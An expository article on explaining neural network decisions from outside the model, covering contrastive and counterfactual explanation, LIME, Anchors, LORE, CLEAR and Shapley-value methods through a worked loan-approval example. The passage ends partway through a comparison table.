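# Explaining neural network decisions by comparing alternative outcomes

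## Explaining a decision from outside the model

A neural network is a computer model that learns from examples how to turn an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, into an output, such as a refusal or a label. People who build, buy, regulate or are affected by these models often want to know why a model gave a particular output. One family of methods can be used to explain outputs without examining the network's internal workings. An investigator changes the input, observes how the output changes, and summarises the pattern in a form people can understand. The summary may be a simpler rule, an estimate of how much each input contributed, or a statement of what would have changed the result. Researchers developed most of these methods for models that classify rows of data, such as credit files, and have since adapted them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

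### The model as a function

From the outside, a model is a function from inputs to outputs. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) writes this function as *b*: *X*ᵐ → *Y*, where *m* is the number of features (the separate facts about a case, such as income or age) and *Y* is the set of possible outcomes. For a record *x*, the model returns *b*(*x*). The definition doesn't include layers, weights or training, so it applies equally to a network with billions of parameters and a one-line rule.

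An invented lender with a one-line rule can therefore stand in for something much larger. Its program approves a loan if income is at least 40 and debt is at most 10, or if savings are at least 30, all in thousands of pounds. In every other case it refuses. Applicants do not know the rule. Two of them will serve as examples:

| | Income | Debt | Savings | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 32 | 14 | 5 | Refuse |
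| Comparison applicant | 50 | 5 | 35 | Approve |

The refused applicant fails every test. The comparison applicant qualifies in two ways, through income and debt together and through savings, which makes the approval harder to explain.

### Why the inside may be out of reach

A black box is a model whose outputs people can observe but whose internal workings they cannot see or cannot understand. Some models are black boxes because companies keep them secret. Guidotti and colleagues cite COMPAS, a proprietary score for an offender's risk of committing another crime. They also cite a study of 500,000 credit records in which the scores from three US credit agencies differed by at least fifty points for 29% of consumers, who had no way to find out why.

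Disclosing a model's internal state would not always help people understand its decisions. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) points out that this state may consist of millions of interdependent values, and that the resulting function may be too complex for a person to comprehend. Someone who can see every value may understand a decision little better than an applicant with no access to the model.

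In other cases the owner lets outsiders use the model only through an interface. This gives them query access, which means they can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls this "black-box access". Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the activations of individual neurons, and white-box access gives full access to the model, including its weights. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators of the leading AI companies' systems had no more than query access as of December 2025.

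*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recommends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because the auditor can choose the inputs, including ones for situations that have not yet arisen, and can reuse the same test after the developer changes the model's architecture. The paper adds that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, though this is true only of the version the auditor queried. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a company can materially alter the system's behaviour without touching the model, by changing a filter, a tool or the routing between models.

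An investigator who cannot query a model may have only a fixed set of past decisions to study. Guidotti and colleagues call this an important variant of the problem but do not cover it, for lack of literature. Journalists at ProPublica used such records to study COMPAS and found that the score marked Black people who did not reoffend as high risk about twice as often as white people who did not reoffend. This finding describes a pattern across many outcomes, but someone would have to run the model again to learn what score one defendant would have received if one fact were changed.

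### Why this rather than that

An applicant who asks "why did you refuse me?" seldom wants to know every cause of the refusal. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. The other thing, which did not happen, is the contrast case. Speakers often leave it unstated. Miller gives the example of asking why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the contrast case is leaving the door shut, but a poor one if it is turning on the air conditioning, since the heat was a reason for doing either.

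The standard formula, which Mittelstadt and colleagues quote, comes from the philosopher Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990). To explain why P rather than Q, one cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Lipton's later essay *Making a Difference* applies the idea to a famine in India. A drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years. The government's failure to stock food explains why the famine came to India rather than to other countries that also had a drought. Both causes are real, and which one answers the question depends on the contrast being drawn.

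Contrastive questions also tend to be easier to answer and more useful. Lipton imagines a car owner who is told every cause of the black smoke coming from the car. Many of those causes also keep the car running, so removing one might just stop the engine. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally leads much more directly to the fault.

The refused applicant could be asking why the lender refused rather than approved, why it refused this application but approved somebody else's, or why it refused this month after approving last month. (Miller takes this classification of contrasts from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber.) The answer to the second question depends a good deal on who the other person is. The refused applicant has a lower income, a higher debt and lower savings than the comparison applicant, and any of these might seem to be the reason. The lender also approves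 a neighbour with an income of 32, a debt of 14 and savings of 30, who differs from the refused applicant only in savings.

Philosophers disagree about whether every explanation has this form. Van Bouwel and Weber hold that questions asked out of plain curiosity need no hidden contrast. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* describes a debate in which some philosophers think all scientific explanations are contrastive and others think none are. The dispute matters little for decisions about people, because someone who has just failed to get a loan has an obvious alternative in mind.

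### The closest possible world

Lipton regards the comparison with another person as second best. The ideal experiment would compare a case with itself, in a world where the effect did not occur. Nobody can observe such a world, so people look for a similar case in this one. Query access removes much of this difficulty where models are concerned, because an investigator can submit the same application again with a single figure altered and read off the answer. (What the answer describes is the model. If the applicant's income really rose, other things in the applicant's life might change with it.)

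We still have to decide what to hold constant. The best-known answer is David Lewis's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when C holds in all the closest possible worlds where A holds, meaning those most similar to the actual world. If the refused applicant's income had been 40, the closest world would leave debt at 14 and savings at 5, and the lender would still refuse. If income had been 40 and debt 10, the lender would approve. Adding a condition to a counterfactual often reverses the result in this way.

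Similarity depends on context. The encyclopedia borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine about whether Caesar would have used the atom bomb or catapults if he had been in charge during the Korean War. Either answer can sound right, depending on whether the conversation is about his brutality or his choice of weapons. The same problem arises in the lender example. The refused applicant would have succeeded with 25 more in savings, or with 8 more in income and 4 less in debt. Which of these worlds is closer depends on how one weighs a pound of savings against a pound of income or debt.

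Lewis also used counterfactuals to define causes. In the simplest version, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Philosophers now generally agree that this definition needs refinement, and the comparison applicant shows one reason. If this applicant's savings are cut from 35 to 5, the lender still approves, based on income and debt. If the savings stay at 35 and the income is cut to 32, the lender also approves, based on savings. By the simple test, neither the income nor the savings caused the approval, even though the lender would not approve if both were cut.

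### Behaviour and mechanism

Queries show which outputs go with which inputs, but not the steps in between. The lender's program might check savings first and look at income only if savings fall short. It might check them in the opposite order, or look up each application in an enormous table of stored answers. All of these programs return the same decision on every application, so no number of queries could tell them apart by their decisions. Mittelstadt and colleagues make the same distinction between work on transparency, which concerns how a model functions internally, and post-hoc interpretation (explanation after the event), which concerns how it behaved and why.

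An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what produced the output. "The program read savings of 35 and did not use the income" is faithful for one of the lender's possible programs and false for another. Nobody can observe faithfulness directly from outside, but experiments can provide evidence against it.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. An applicant who wants to know how to get a loan does not need to know the order of the checks, but an engineer who has to repair the program may. Justifying a decision is a separate task, which Miller describes as giving reasons for thinking the decision is a good one. A lender could do that with figures on past defaults, without revealing anything about how its program reached the decision.

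### Approximating, comparing and simulating

Investigators working from outside the model have three main strategies. They can approximate the model, compare its decision with what would have happened otherwise, or test whether an observer can simulate the model.

To approximate a model, they fit a surrogate, i.e. a simple, readable model that imitates the outputs of the complex one. A global surrogate covers all inputs and a local one covers the neighbourhood of a single decision. Fidelity measures how closely the imitation matches the original over a stated set of inputs. For a surrogate *c*, a model *b* and a set of records *D*, the simplest measure is

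fidelity = (number of records *x* in *D* for which *c*(*x*) = *b*(*x*)) ÷ (number of records in *D*).

Guidotti and colleagues observe that fidelity is calculated in the same way as accuracy, with the black box's outputs in place of the correct answers. A surrogate can therefore have perfect fidelity to a model that is usually wrong. It can also match the model on every input in a badly chosen set but differ from it on others. The rule "approve if savings are at least 30" matches the lender's decisions on both applicants in the table. Suppose the lender also approves a third applicant, with an income of 50, a debt of 5 and no savings. The rule would reject this applicant, so its fidelity on all three is two thirds.

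Mittelstadt and colleagues give the fullest discussion of what such approximations are worth, comparing them with scientific models. Newtonian physics is good enough for much everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales, and it is useful because engineers know roughly where that happens. Similarly, the savings rule is exactly right for applicants with incomes below 40 but can fail above 40. An analyst who knows this boundary can use the rule safely. But a refused applicant who hears only "it depends on your savings" won't learn that a higher income and a smaller debt would also have been enough.

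The three authors draw on the philosopher Mary Hesse, who sorted a scientific model's properties into those that match the real thing, those that do not, and those whose status is unknown. Anyone who relies on a surrogate needs to know which of its properties belong in each group. In the authors' view, researchers generally failed to provide this information and presented descriptions that were at best "locally reliable but globally misleading" as explanations. These limits are hard to avoid because simplicity, breadth and accuracy trade off against one another. The savings rule could cover every income only if it became less accurate or expanded into the lender's full rule.

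Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer comparison. An investigator can check a statement such as "Had your savings been 30, the lender would have approved" exactly, with one query. They point to a method they had proposed earlier, which searches for a nearby input with the desired outcome. They acknowledge that its weak point is relevance, since a single alternative may be of no use to the person who receives it. For example, a suggestion to save another 25,000 pounds is little help to someone who has 5,000. Whoever chooses the explanation also has some power over the person who hears it. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that an explainer could attribute a decision to an acceptable feature, such as a postcode, that is a proxy for a legally protected one.

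The remaining strategy is to test an explanation on an observer. Simulatability is how well someone who has the explanation can predict the model's output on related inputs. (Mittelstadt and colleagues use the word in an older sense, for a model simple enough that a person can grasp all of it.) If the lender writes that it refused the loan because income was below 40, an observer will probably expect it to approve someone with an income of 45, a debt of 14 and savings of 5. The lender refuses that person too, because of the debt. The letter contained no false figure but still misled its reader about the rule. Measuring fidelity would not have revealed this without further work, because a letter, unlike a surrogate, yields no predictions to count until someone reads it and makes a guess.

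## Fitting a simple model around one decision

A local surrogate has an easier task than a global one because it only has to match the lender's program on applications similar to the refused one. The best-known way to build one is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). "Model-agnostic" means the method needs only query access and works the same way on any model.

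### How LIME works

LIME first describes the input in terms a person can understand. It represents a text as a list of words and an image as a set of patches of similar pixels. Each word or patch has the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, so the original input is all ones. The model may take a different form of input, such as long lists of numbers that encode the words, so LIME converts every altered version back into that form before querying the model.

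The software then makes thousands of altered versions by switching randomly chosen ones to zeros. In a text this deletes words, and in an image it turns patches grey. LIME sends each version *z* to the model *b* and records the output *b*(*z*), usually the probability of one outcome. It gives each version a weight that shrinks with its distance *D* from the original input *x*:

π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² ÷ σ²)

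The kernel width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A version at distance σ has a weight of about 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has a weight of about 0.02.

Finally, LIME fits a linear surrogate *c*, which multiplies each 1 or 0 by a number and adds up the results. The aim is to find the *c* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) × (*b*(*z*) − *c*(*z*′))² + Ω(*c*)

where *z*′ is the row of ones and zeros that stands for *z*. The first term adds up the surrogate's squared errors, counting those near *x* most heavily. The second term, Ω, is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at zero for a surrogate with up to *K* features and at infinity for a longer one. Finding the exact minimum would take too long. LIME therefore picks *K* features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then sets their weights by least squares. The user sees a short list of words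 or patches, each with a positive or negative weight.

Such a list can reveal a fault that accuracy figures don't show. One classifier in the LIME paper sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism and was right 94% of the time. LIME's list for one message included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects.

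LIME's developers also tested whether it helps people notice a bad model. They deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without any. Before seeing any explanations, ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so a second look at the photographs may account for part of the change.

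Students can find an explanation convincing even if it is wrong about the model, so LIME was also tested on classifiers for which the correct explanation was known. These classifiers were trained to use no more than ten words for any one review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. However, they were small decision trees and sparse linear models, which a linear surrogate can approximate much more easily than a large neural network.

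### Two neighbourhoods for the refused applicant

The refused applicant has an income of 32, a debt of 14 and savings of 5. Suppose that applicants typically differ from the average by 8 in income, 4 in debt and 10 in savings. To stay close to this applicant, an investigator might draw samples in which each figure changes by less than its typical deviation. Every sample fails both of the lender's tests (an income of at least 40 with a debt of at most 10, or savings of at least 30), so the lender refuses them all. The best surrogate always predicts "refuse" and gives every feature a weight of zero. It fits the samples perfectly, but the applicant learns only that small changes would make no difference.

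The investigator could instead mix the refused applicant with the comparison applicant. Taking each figure from one or the other gives eight applications. Let 1 mark the refused applicant's value and 0 the comparison applicant's, and let all eight count equally. Least squares then gives

*c* = 1.25 − 0.25 × income − 0.25 × debt − 0.75 × savings

| Income | Debt | Savings | Lender (1 = approve) | Surrogate |
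|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 14 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 14 | 5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 14 | 35 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 14 | 35 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 5 | 35 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 5 | 35 | 1 | 1.25 |

A common measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. Here the surrogate's squared errors add up to 0.5, and the squared differences between the lender's decisions and their average add up to 1.875. R² is therefore 1 − 0.5 ÷ 1.875, or about 0.73.

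The weights are correct as averages. With the comparison applicant's savings the lender approves all four mixtures, and with the refused applicant's savings it approves one in four, a drop of 0.75. But the refused applicant could easily misread the smaller weights to mean that a higher income would bring approval a quarter of the way closer, when a higher income does nothing unless debt also falls. A sum of separate weights cannot represent that condition. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a model may have no faithful linear explanation if it is highly non-linear even close to the input.

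### How wide the neighbourhood should be

The width of the kernel changes these weights. A very narrow kernel leaves only the refused applicant and the three mixtures that differ from that applicant in one figure. Of these, the lender approves only the one with savings of 35. The surrogate now puts a weight of −1 on savings and zero on income and debt, and it fits the four applications exactly. Its fidelity is higher than with the wider kernel, but its weights no longer show one of the two ways to get a loan.

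The meaning of "narrow" also depends on how the investigator measures distance. Among the mixtures, the nearest approval comes from changing savings alone. Measured in typical deviations, savings would have to move by 2.5, while income and debt would have to move by 1 each, a combined distance of about 1.4, so the nearest approval comes from changing income and debt.

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) fit several straight lines to the curve of a score that depends on one number. The lines are all centred on the same point, but each covers a range of a different width. Some rise and others fall, so two people with the same score could receive opposite explanations of it.

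The lines are also poor guides to action. Suppose someone wants a score of −10 or below. The line that matches the curve exactly at the starting point predicts that score at an input of −2.5, where the true score is 91.5. Two other lines are flat, which implies that no score except 0 is possible. A fourth predicts the target score near 0.9, which is a local peak. A direct search for a counterfactual finds the nearest input that works, 2.15. Wachter and colleagues compare the problem to telling a driver which way is north. Pointing is good enough for a short trip, but on a longer one the road may double back, so the best answer depends on how far the driver is going. They add that 2.15 would not help someone who wanted to know the local slope.

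LIME's software sets the default width to ¾√*n* typical deviations for *n* features, or about 1.3 for the lender's three features. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, object that a width this large "cannot be regarded as truly local". They measured how much LIME's surrogate differed from several models at six widths. For a neural network trained on a wine dataset with 13 features, the typical error in the predicted probability was 0.064 at a width of 0.1, 0.499 at the default and 0.811 at a width of 4. By comparison, a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5.

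Where the model's output hardly changes, a surrogate can have almost no error and still be useless to the applicant, as the first lender calculation shows. The narrowest possible kernel may therefore not be the best choice, even though it looks best in these figures.

### What happens when LIME runs again

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same decision can give different weights. A run on the lender that drew only the four mixtures that the narrow kernel kept would put all the weight on savings. A run that drew only the four mixtures with savings of 5 would give income and debt −0.5 each and savings 0. Drawing more samples fixes this when there are three features, because there are only eight mixtures. With thirty features there are more than a billion, and any run will sample only a tiny fraction of them.

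*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its many variants, lists stability among the method's main difficulties, along with fidelity and poor fit to particular kinds of data. How unstable LIME is depends on the data and the measure. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) ran ordinary LIME repeatedly on eight datasets and compared the lists of weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional. The average similarity was at least 0.98 on every dataset.

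LIME's explanations can be consistent and still fit the model poorly. On a dataset of handwritten digits, LIME scored 0.98 for stability, but its R² was only 0.24, meaning that the surrogate accounted for less than a quarter of the model's local variation. An investigator who ran it twice and got the same answer would have had little reason to suspect the poor fit.

### Rules instead of weights

A list of weights also doesn't show which other inputs it applies to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, describe a model that judges film reviews. For "This movie is not bad", LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight. A reader might wrongly assume that "not" is also positive in a review containing "not good".

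Their alternative is a rule that keeps the output the same whatever happens to the rest of the input. They call it an anchor. For the film review, the anchor is "if 'not' and 'bad' both appear, the model predicts a positive review". A rule *A* qualifies if its precision is high enough:

precision(*A*) = share of samples satisfying *A* for which *b*(*z*) = *b*(*x*) ≥ 0.95

A rule's coverage is the share of all samples that satisfy it. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping several candidate rules at each step. It concentrates its queries on the candidates that are hardest to rank, and returns the qualifying rule with the widest coverage it has found.

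Four of the eight lender mixtures satisfy "savings are 5", and the lender approves one of them, so the rule has a precision of 75%. Adding "income is 32" raises the precision to 100%, with a coverage of 25%. Adding "debt is 14" instead gives the same precision and coverage. Both anchors are true, and the applicant could receive either.

In tests on three tabular datasets, a simulated user who relied on anchors correctly predicted the model's output in 93% to nearly 100% of the cases the anchors covered. A simulated user who applied LIME's weights to every case was right in 66% to 81%. This comparison is harsh on LIME because the second user made predictions even in doubtful cases. When that user could skip enough doubtful cases to match the precision of anchors, neither method consistently covered more cases.

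In the same study, 26 students also tried to predict a model's answers, and were told to reply "I don't know" unless they were very confident. In one task, where the model answered questions about a photograph, the students' predictions were right 61.5% of the time with no explanation, 57.5% with one LIME explanation, and 93% with one anchor. Students with an anchor made predictions for only 32% of the questions, compared with 72% for those with LIME. The anchor seems to have helped mainly by making clear when it did not apply.

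Anchors become long near a decision boundary, where almost any change might alter the output. In one case, the model gave a man a 0.57 probability of earning more than $50,000, and the anchor listed nine of his twelve recorded characteristics, making it a rule that describes hardly anyone else.

An anchor also doesn't show what would have changed the decision. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) introduces LORE, a system that does. LORE creates samples with a genetic algorithm, which starts with copies of the applicant, then mixes and mutates their features over ten generations. The algorithm selects for close neighbours with the same decision in one population and the opposite decision in the other. Because it searches for approvals, it avoids the empty result of the first lender calculation. LORE then trains a decision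 tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) on both populations. The branch that leads to the applicant's decision becomes the explanation, and branches that lead to the opposite decision become counterfactual rules.

For the lender, the tree might check whether savings are at least 30, then whether income is at least 40, then whether debt is at most 10. The refused applicant's rule would be "savings below 30 and income below 40, so refuse". The applicant could get approval by changing savings alone or by changing both income and debt. LORE keeps only the counterfactual rules that need the fewest changes, so its explanation would include only the savings change, even if that is harder for the applicant than changing income and debt.

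Guidotti and colleagues measured how often each surrogate reproduced the model's decision on the case it was meant to explain. LORE beat LIME on all three datasets when the model was a random forest (a large collection of decision trees). When the model was a neural network, LIME did better on two of the three, with 99.8% against LORE's 91.8% on one of them. LORE's counterfactuals were much less reliable than its rules. When the researchers built an example from a counterfactual rule and submitted it to the model, the model's decision matched the tree's only about 59% of the time. A single query can catch such an error, so it is hard to justify sending an applicant an untested counterfactual.

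### Testing the surrogate where the decision changes

In *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, White and d'Avila Garcez (2019) use queries of this kind to test the surrogate. They had examined LIME's online tutorial, which explains a model that classifies irises. In about 20% of the explanations, the surrogate's estimate for the flower being explained differed from the model's probability by more than 0.4. The software did not display the estimate, so users could not see the discrepancy.

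The CLEAR method first changes one feature at a time until the model's decision flips, and records the size of each change. It then selects about 200 samples balanced across the decisions and fits a regression that must pass through the original case. The regression may include squared terms and interactions, such as income multiplied by debt. CLEAR uses this equation to estimate how far each feature would have to move to flip the decision, and compares the estimates with the changes it recorded. It can also add the points where the decision flipped to the samples and fit the equation again.

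In one example, a neural network gave a patient a 0.69 probability of diabetes. The regression estimated that the patient's glucose reading would have to fall by 0.512, on a rescaled measure, to bring the probability down to 0.5. The reading actually had to fall by 0.557, so the estimate was off by 0.045.

Across five datasets, between 55% and 99.8% of CLEAR's estimates were within 0.25 of the true change when it used the flipping points, compared with between 12% and 30% of LIME's. CLEAR's developers acknowledge that LIME was not designed for this test, but they think any good explanation should pass it. A surrogate can fit its neighbourhood very well as a whole and still be wrong about how much an applicant would have to change. In one experiment, CLEAR's regressions had an average R² of 0.97 and matched 98% of the model's classifications, but only 59% of the estimated changes were within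 0.25 of the true change.

CLEAR changes one feature at a time, so it can miss combinations of changes that flip the decision. For the refused applicant, it would find that 25 more in savings flips the decision and that no change to income alone or debt alone does, but it would miss that changing income and debt together also works. White and d'Avila Garcez suggest adding counterfactuals that change several features as future work.

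### Surrogates that bend and branch

More recent methods replace LIME's straight line with something more flexible. Shrestha and colleagues build their surrogate, HF-LIME, from hinges, which are functions that stay at zero up to some threshold and then rise in a straight line. Adding several hinges together gives a line that bends. HF-LIME also draws its samples directly from a ball around the case, so most of them are useful, whereas LIME samples widely and gives the distant samples little weight.

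HF-LIME's typical error was 64.8% lower than LIME's across five datasets, three types of model and six kernel widths. Most of that gain appears to come from the sampling, because LEMON, an earlier method that also samples from a ball but fits a straight line, had an error 47% lower than LIME's. The test samples came from the same kind of ball, which probably helped both methods.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a neural decision tree instead. They first fit an ordinary decision tree to the samples around a case. They then soften each yes-or-no threshold into a gradual transition, and adjust all the thresholds together with the same training procedure that neural networks use. The model they set out to explain was a neural network with four hidden layers. The following figures are R² on samples around each case:

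| Dataset | Linear LIME | Ordinary tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames house prices | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural tree had a higher R² than linear LIME on all eight datasets except Ames. For California house prices, an ordinary tree achieved most of the improvement and is easier to read. For diabetes and Ames, the ordinary tree was much worse than linear LIME. The best shape for a surrogate evidently depends on the model and the data, so an investigator should compare the fit of more than one before choosing.

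Explanations also become less stable when the fitted model is more flexible. On the digits, the similarity between repeated explanations fell from 0.98 with linear LIME to 0.82 with the neural tree. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos see some benefit in this, since varied explanations give the user more chances to find a good one. That may suit an engineer who can run the method many times, but an applicant who receives a single refusal letter cannot tell whether another run would have given a different reason.

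## Dividing the outcome among the inputs

The weights in a local surrogate may not add up to the actual change in the decision. The lender's decision is 1 (approve) for the comparison applicant and 0 (refuse) for the refused applicant, a fall of 1. But the weights of the surrogate fitted to all eight mixtures of the two applicants add up to a fall of 1.25. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, divides the change into shares that always add up to it exactly.

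### The Shapley value

The idea comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players create value together and how they might share it. A game assigns a payoff *v*(*S*) to every group *S* of players. When a player joins a group, the payoff changes by an amount that can depend on who has already joined. Shapley therefore averaged this change over every order in which the players could join.

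To apply this to a model, an investigator treats the features as players and the model's output as the payoff. A feature that has joined takes its value from the case under explanation. A feature that has not joined takes a baseline value. Here the refused applicant is the case and the comparison applicant supplies the baseline, so the payoff is 1 before any feature joins and 0 once all three have. The table gives the change in the lender's decision as each feature joins, for all six orders:

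| Order of joining | Income | Debt | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, savings | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Income, savings, debt | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Debt, income, savings | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Debt, savings, income | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Savings, income, debt | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Savings, debt, income | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−1/6** | **−1/6** | **−2/3** |

In the top row, income falls to 32 and debt rises to 14, but the lender still approves because savings are 35. It refuses only when savings fall to 5. If savings fall first, the lender still approves based on income and debt, then refuses as soon as either of those changes.

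For *n* features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum covers every group *S* that does not contain feature *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in the group. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before *i*. For savings, this share is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for income alone, 1/6 for debt alone and 1/3 for income and debt together. Savings change nothing when they join the empty group and lower the payoff by 1 when they join any of the others, so their value is −(1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3) = −2/3.

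The argument for this division rests on four axioms, which are conditions a fair division should satisfy. The shares must add up to the whole change (efficiency). Two features that make the same difference to every group must receive the same share (symmetry), as income and debt do here. A feature that never makes a difference must receive nothing (dummy). If the payoff is the sum of two games, each share must be the sum of the shares in those games (additivity). Only the Shapley value satisfies all four. Additivity is the hardest to justify. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes a game theory textbook that describes it as "not nearly so innocent" as the other axioms the textbook lists.

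The axioms do not determine the baseline. If the baseline were an approved applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 5 and no savings, the refused applicant's attributions would be −1/2 for income, −1/2 for debt and 0 for savings.

### Estimating the values with fewer queries

The exact calculation requires the payoff of every group, and *n* features form 2ⁿ groups. The lender needs eight queries, and each extra feature doubles the number. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a framework that includes KernelSHAP, a method that requires less computation.

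KernelSHAP follows the same steps as LIME, but with a different kernel. Lundberg and Lee proved that the surrogate's weights are exactly the Shapley values if the regression covers every group, has no penalty for complexity, and gives a group of *k* features the weight

π = (*n* − 1) ÷ [*C*(*n*, *k*) × *k* × (*n* − *k*)]

where *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of groups of that size. The weight is infinite when *k* is 0 or *n*, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at the baseline and at the case itself.

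For the lender, every group of one or two features has a weight of 1/3, so the six mixtures between the two applicants count equally. The surrogate starts at 1 and must reach 0, so its three feature weights must sum to −1. Income and debt have the same effect, so each has the same weight, *a*, which leaves −1 − 2*a* for savings. The squared errors over the six mixtures add up to 12*a*² + 4*a* + 1. This sum is smallest at *a* = −1/6, which gives savings a weight of −2/3, as before.

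With more features, the weights become very uneven. With ten, a group of one or nine counts seventy times as much as a group of five. LIME, by contrast, gives the most weight to versions close to the original input. Lundberg and Lee's earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), found that the two kernels divide non-linear effects quite differently.

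When there are too many groups to query, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a random sample of them. The same 2016 paper found this much more accurate than averaging over a random sample of orders, both for a decision tree with ten features and for one that used only three of a hundred. A likely reason is that each query in the regression helps to estimate every feature's value, whereas a query made while following one order helps to estimate at most two.

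A simple refinement is to query groups of features in pairs, matching each group with the group of all the features it leaves out. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) proved in *PolySHAP* that this gives exactly the same estimates as a more complicated surrogate with an extra term for every pair of features.

Better sampling brings the estimates closer to the true Shapley values, but even exact values can predict the model's output badly. For an applicant with an income of 32, a debt of 14 and savings of 35, the Shapley values give 1 − 1/6 − 1/6, or two thirds of an approval, although the lender approves this applicant outright.

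### Effects that belong to combinations

The prediction is wrong because none of the three changes has any effect when made alone to the comparison applicant. Only combinations of them lead to a refusal.

*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) describes such effects with the Möbius transform, which gives each group of features a number equal to the group's effect minus the numbers for all the smaller groups inside it. In the lender example, the number is −1 for income and savings, −1 for debt and savings, +1 for all three features, and 0 for every other group. The +1 corrects a double count, because changing all three features completes both harmful pairs but the lender can withdraw its approval only once.

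The Shapley value splits each of these numbers equally among the group's members. Savings receive −1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 = −2/3, and income receives −1/2 + 1/3 = −1/6. An applicant who sees only these totals cannot tell which combinations produced them.

Words can also have a different effect together than they have separately. Kang and colleagues gave the review "Her acting never fails to impress" to BERT, a language model trained in this case to judge whether reviews are positive. "Never" and "fails" each had a strong negative effect, but together they had a strong positive one. The model scored the full sentence at +0.98 and the sentence without "never" at −0.96.

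Calculating every interaction also takes 2ⁿ queries, which is far too many for a prompt of several thousand words. But most interactions seem to be negligible. In three models with about 20 features each, a few thousand of the roughly one million possible interactions were enough to reproduce the outputs almost perfectly.

Kang and colleagues use this sparsity to make fewer queries. They choose which features to hide so that they can calculate the totals of known sets of interactions from the outputs. If a set contains only one large interaction, they can identify it with a few extra queries. Subtracting it from the other totals that include it may leave another set with only one large interaction, which they can identify in the same way. The approach borrows from group testing, which began as a way to screen soldiers for syphilis by pooling their blood samples.

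If an input of *n* features has *K* important interactions with at most *t* features each, the number of queries grows in proportion to *K* × *t* × log *n*. A text twice as long therefore needs only slightly more queries. The proofs assume that the important interactions are scattered at random, which may not be true of real language.

### Finding interactions in long texts

In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report that the 2024 algorithm failed in practice because the Möbius transform amplifies small variations in the model's output. Their replacement, SPEX, uses a Fourier transform, which keeps small variations small. It compares the outputs when an even number of a group's words are missing with the outputs when an odd number are missing. SPEX chooses which words to hide using an error-correcting code, a tool for recovering messages from noisy signals, and treats the identity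 of an important interaction as the message.

At the setting used in the main tests, SPEX needed 31,488 queries for a text of 100 words and 43,008 for one of 1,000 words. Kang and colleagues tested the resulting surrogates on 10,000 randomly masked versions of each text. They call their measure faithfulness, but it is R², a measure of fidelity:

| Input | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
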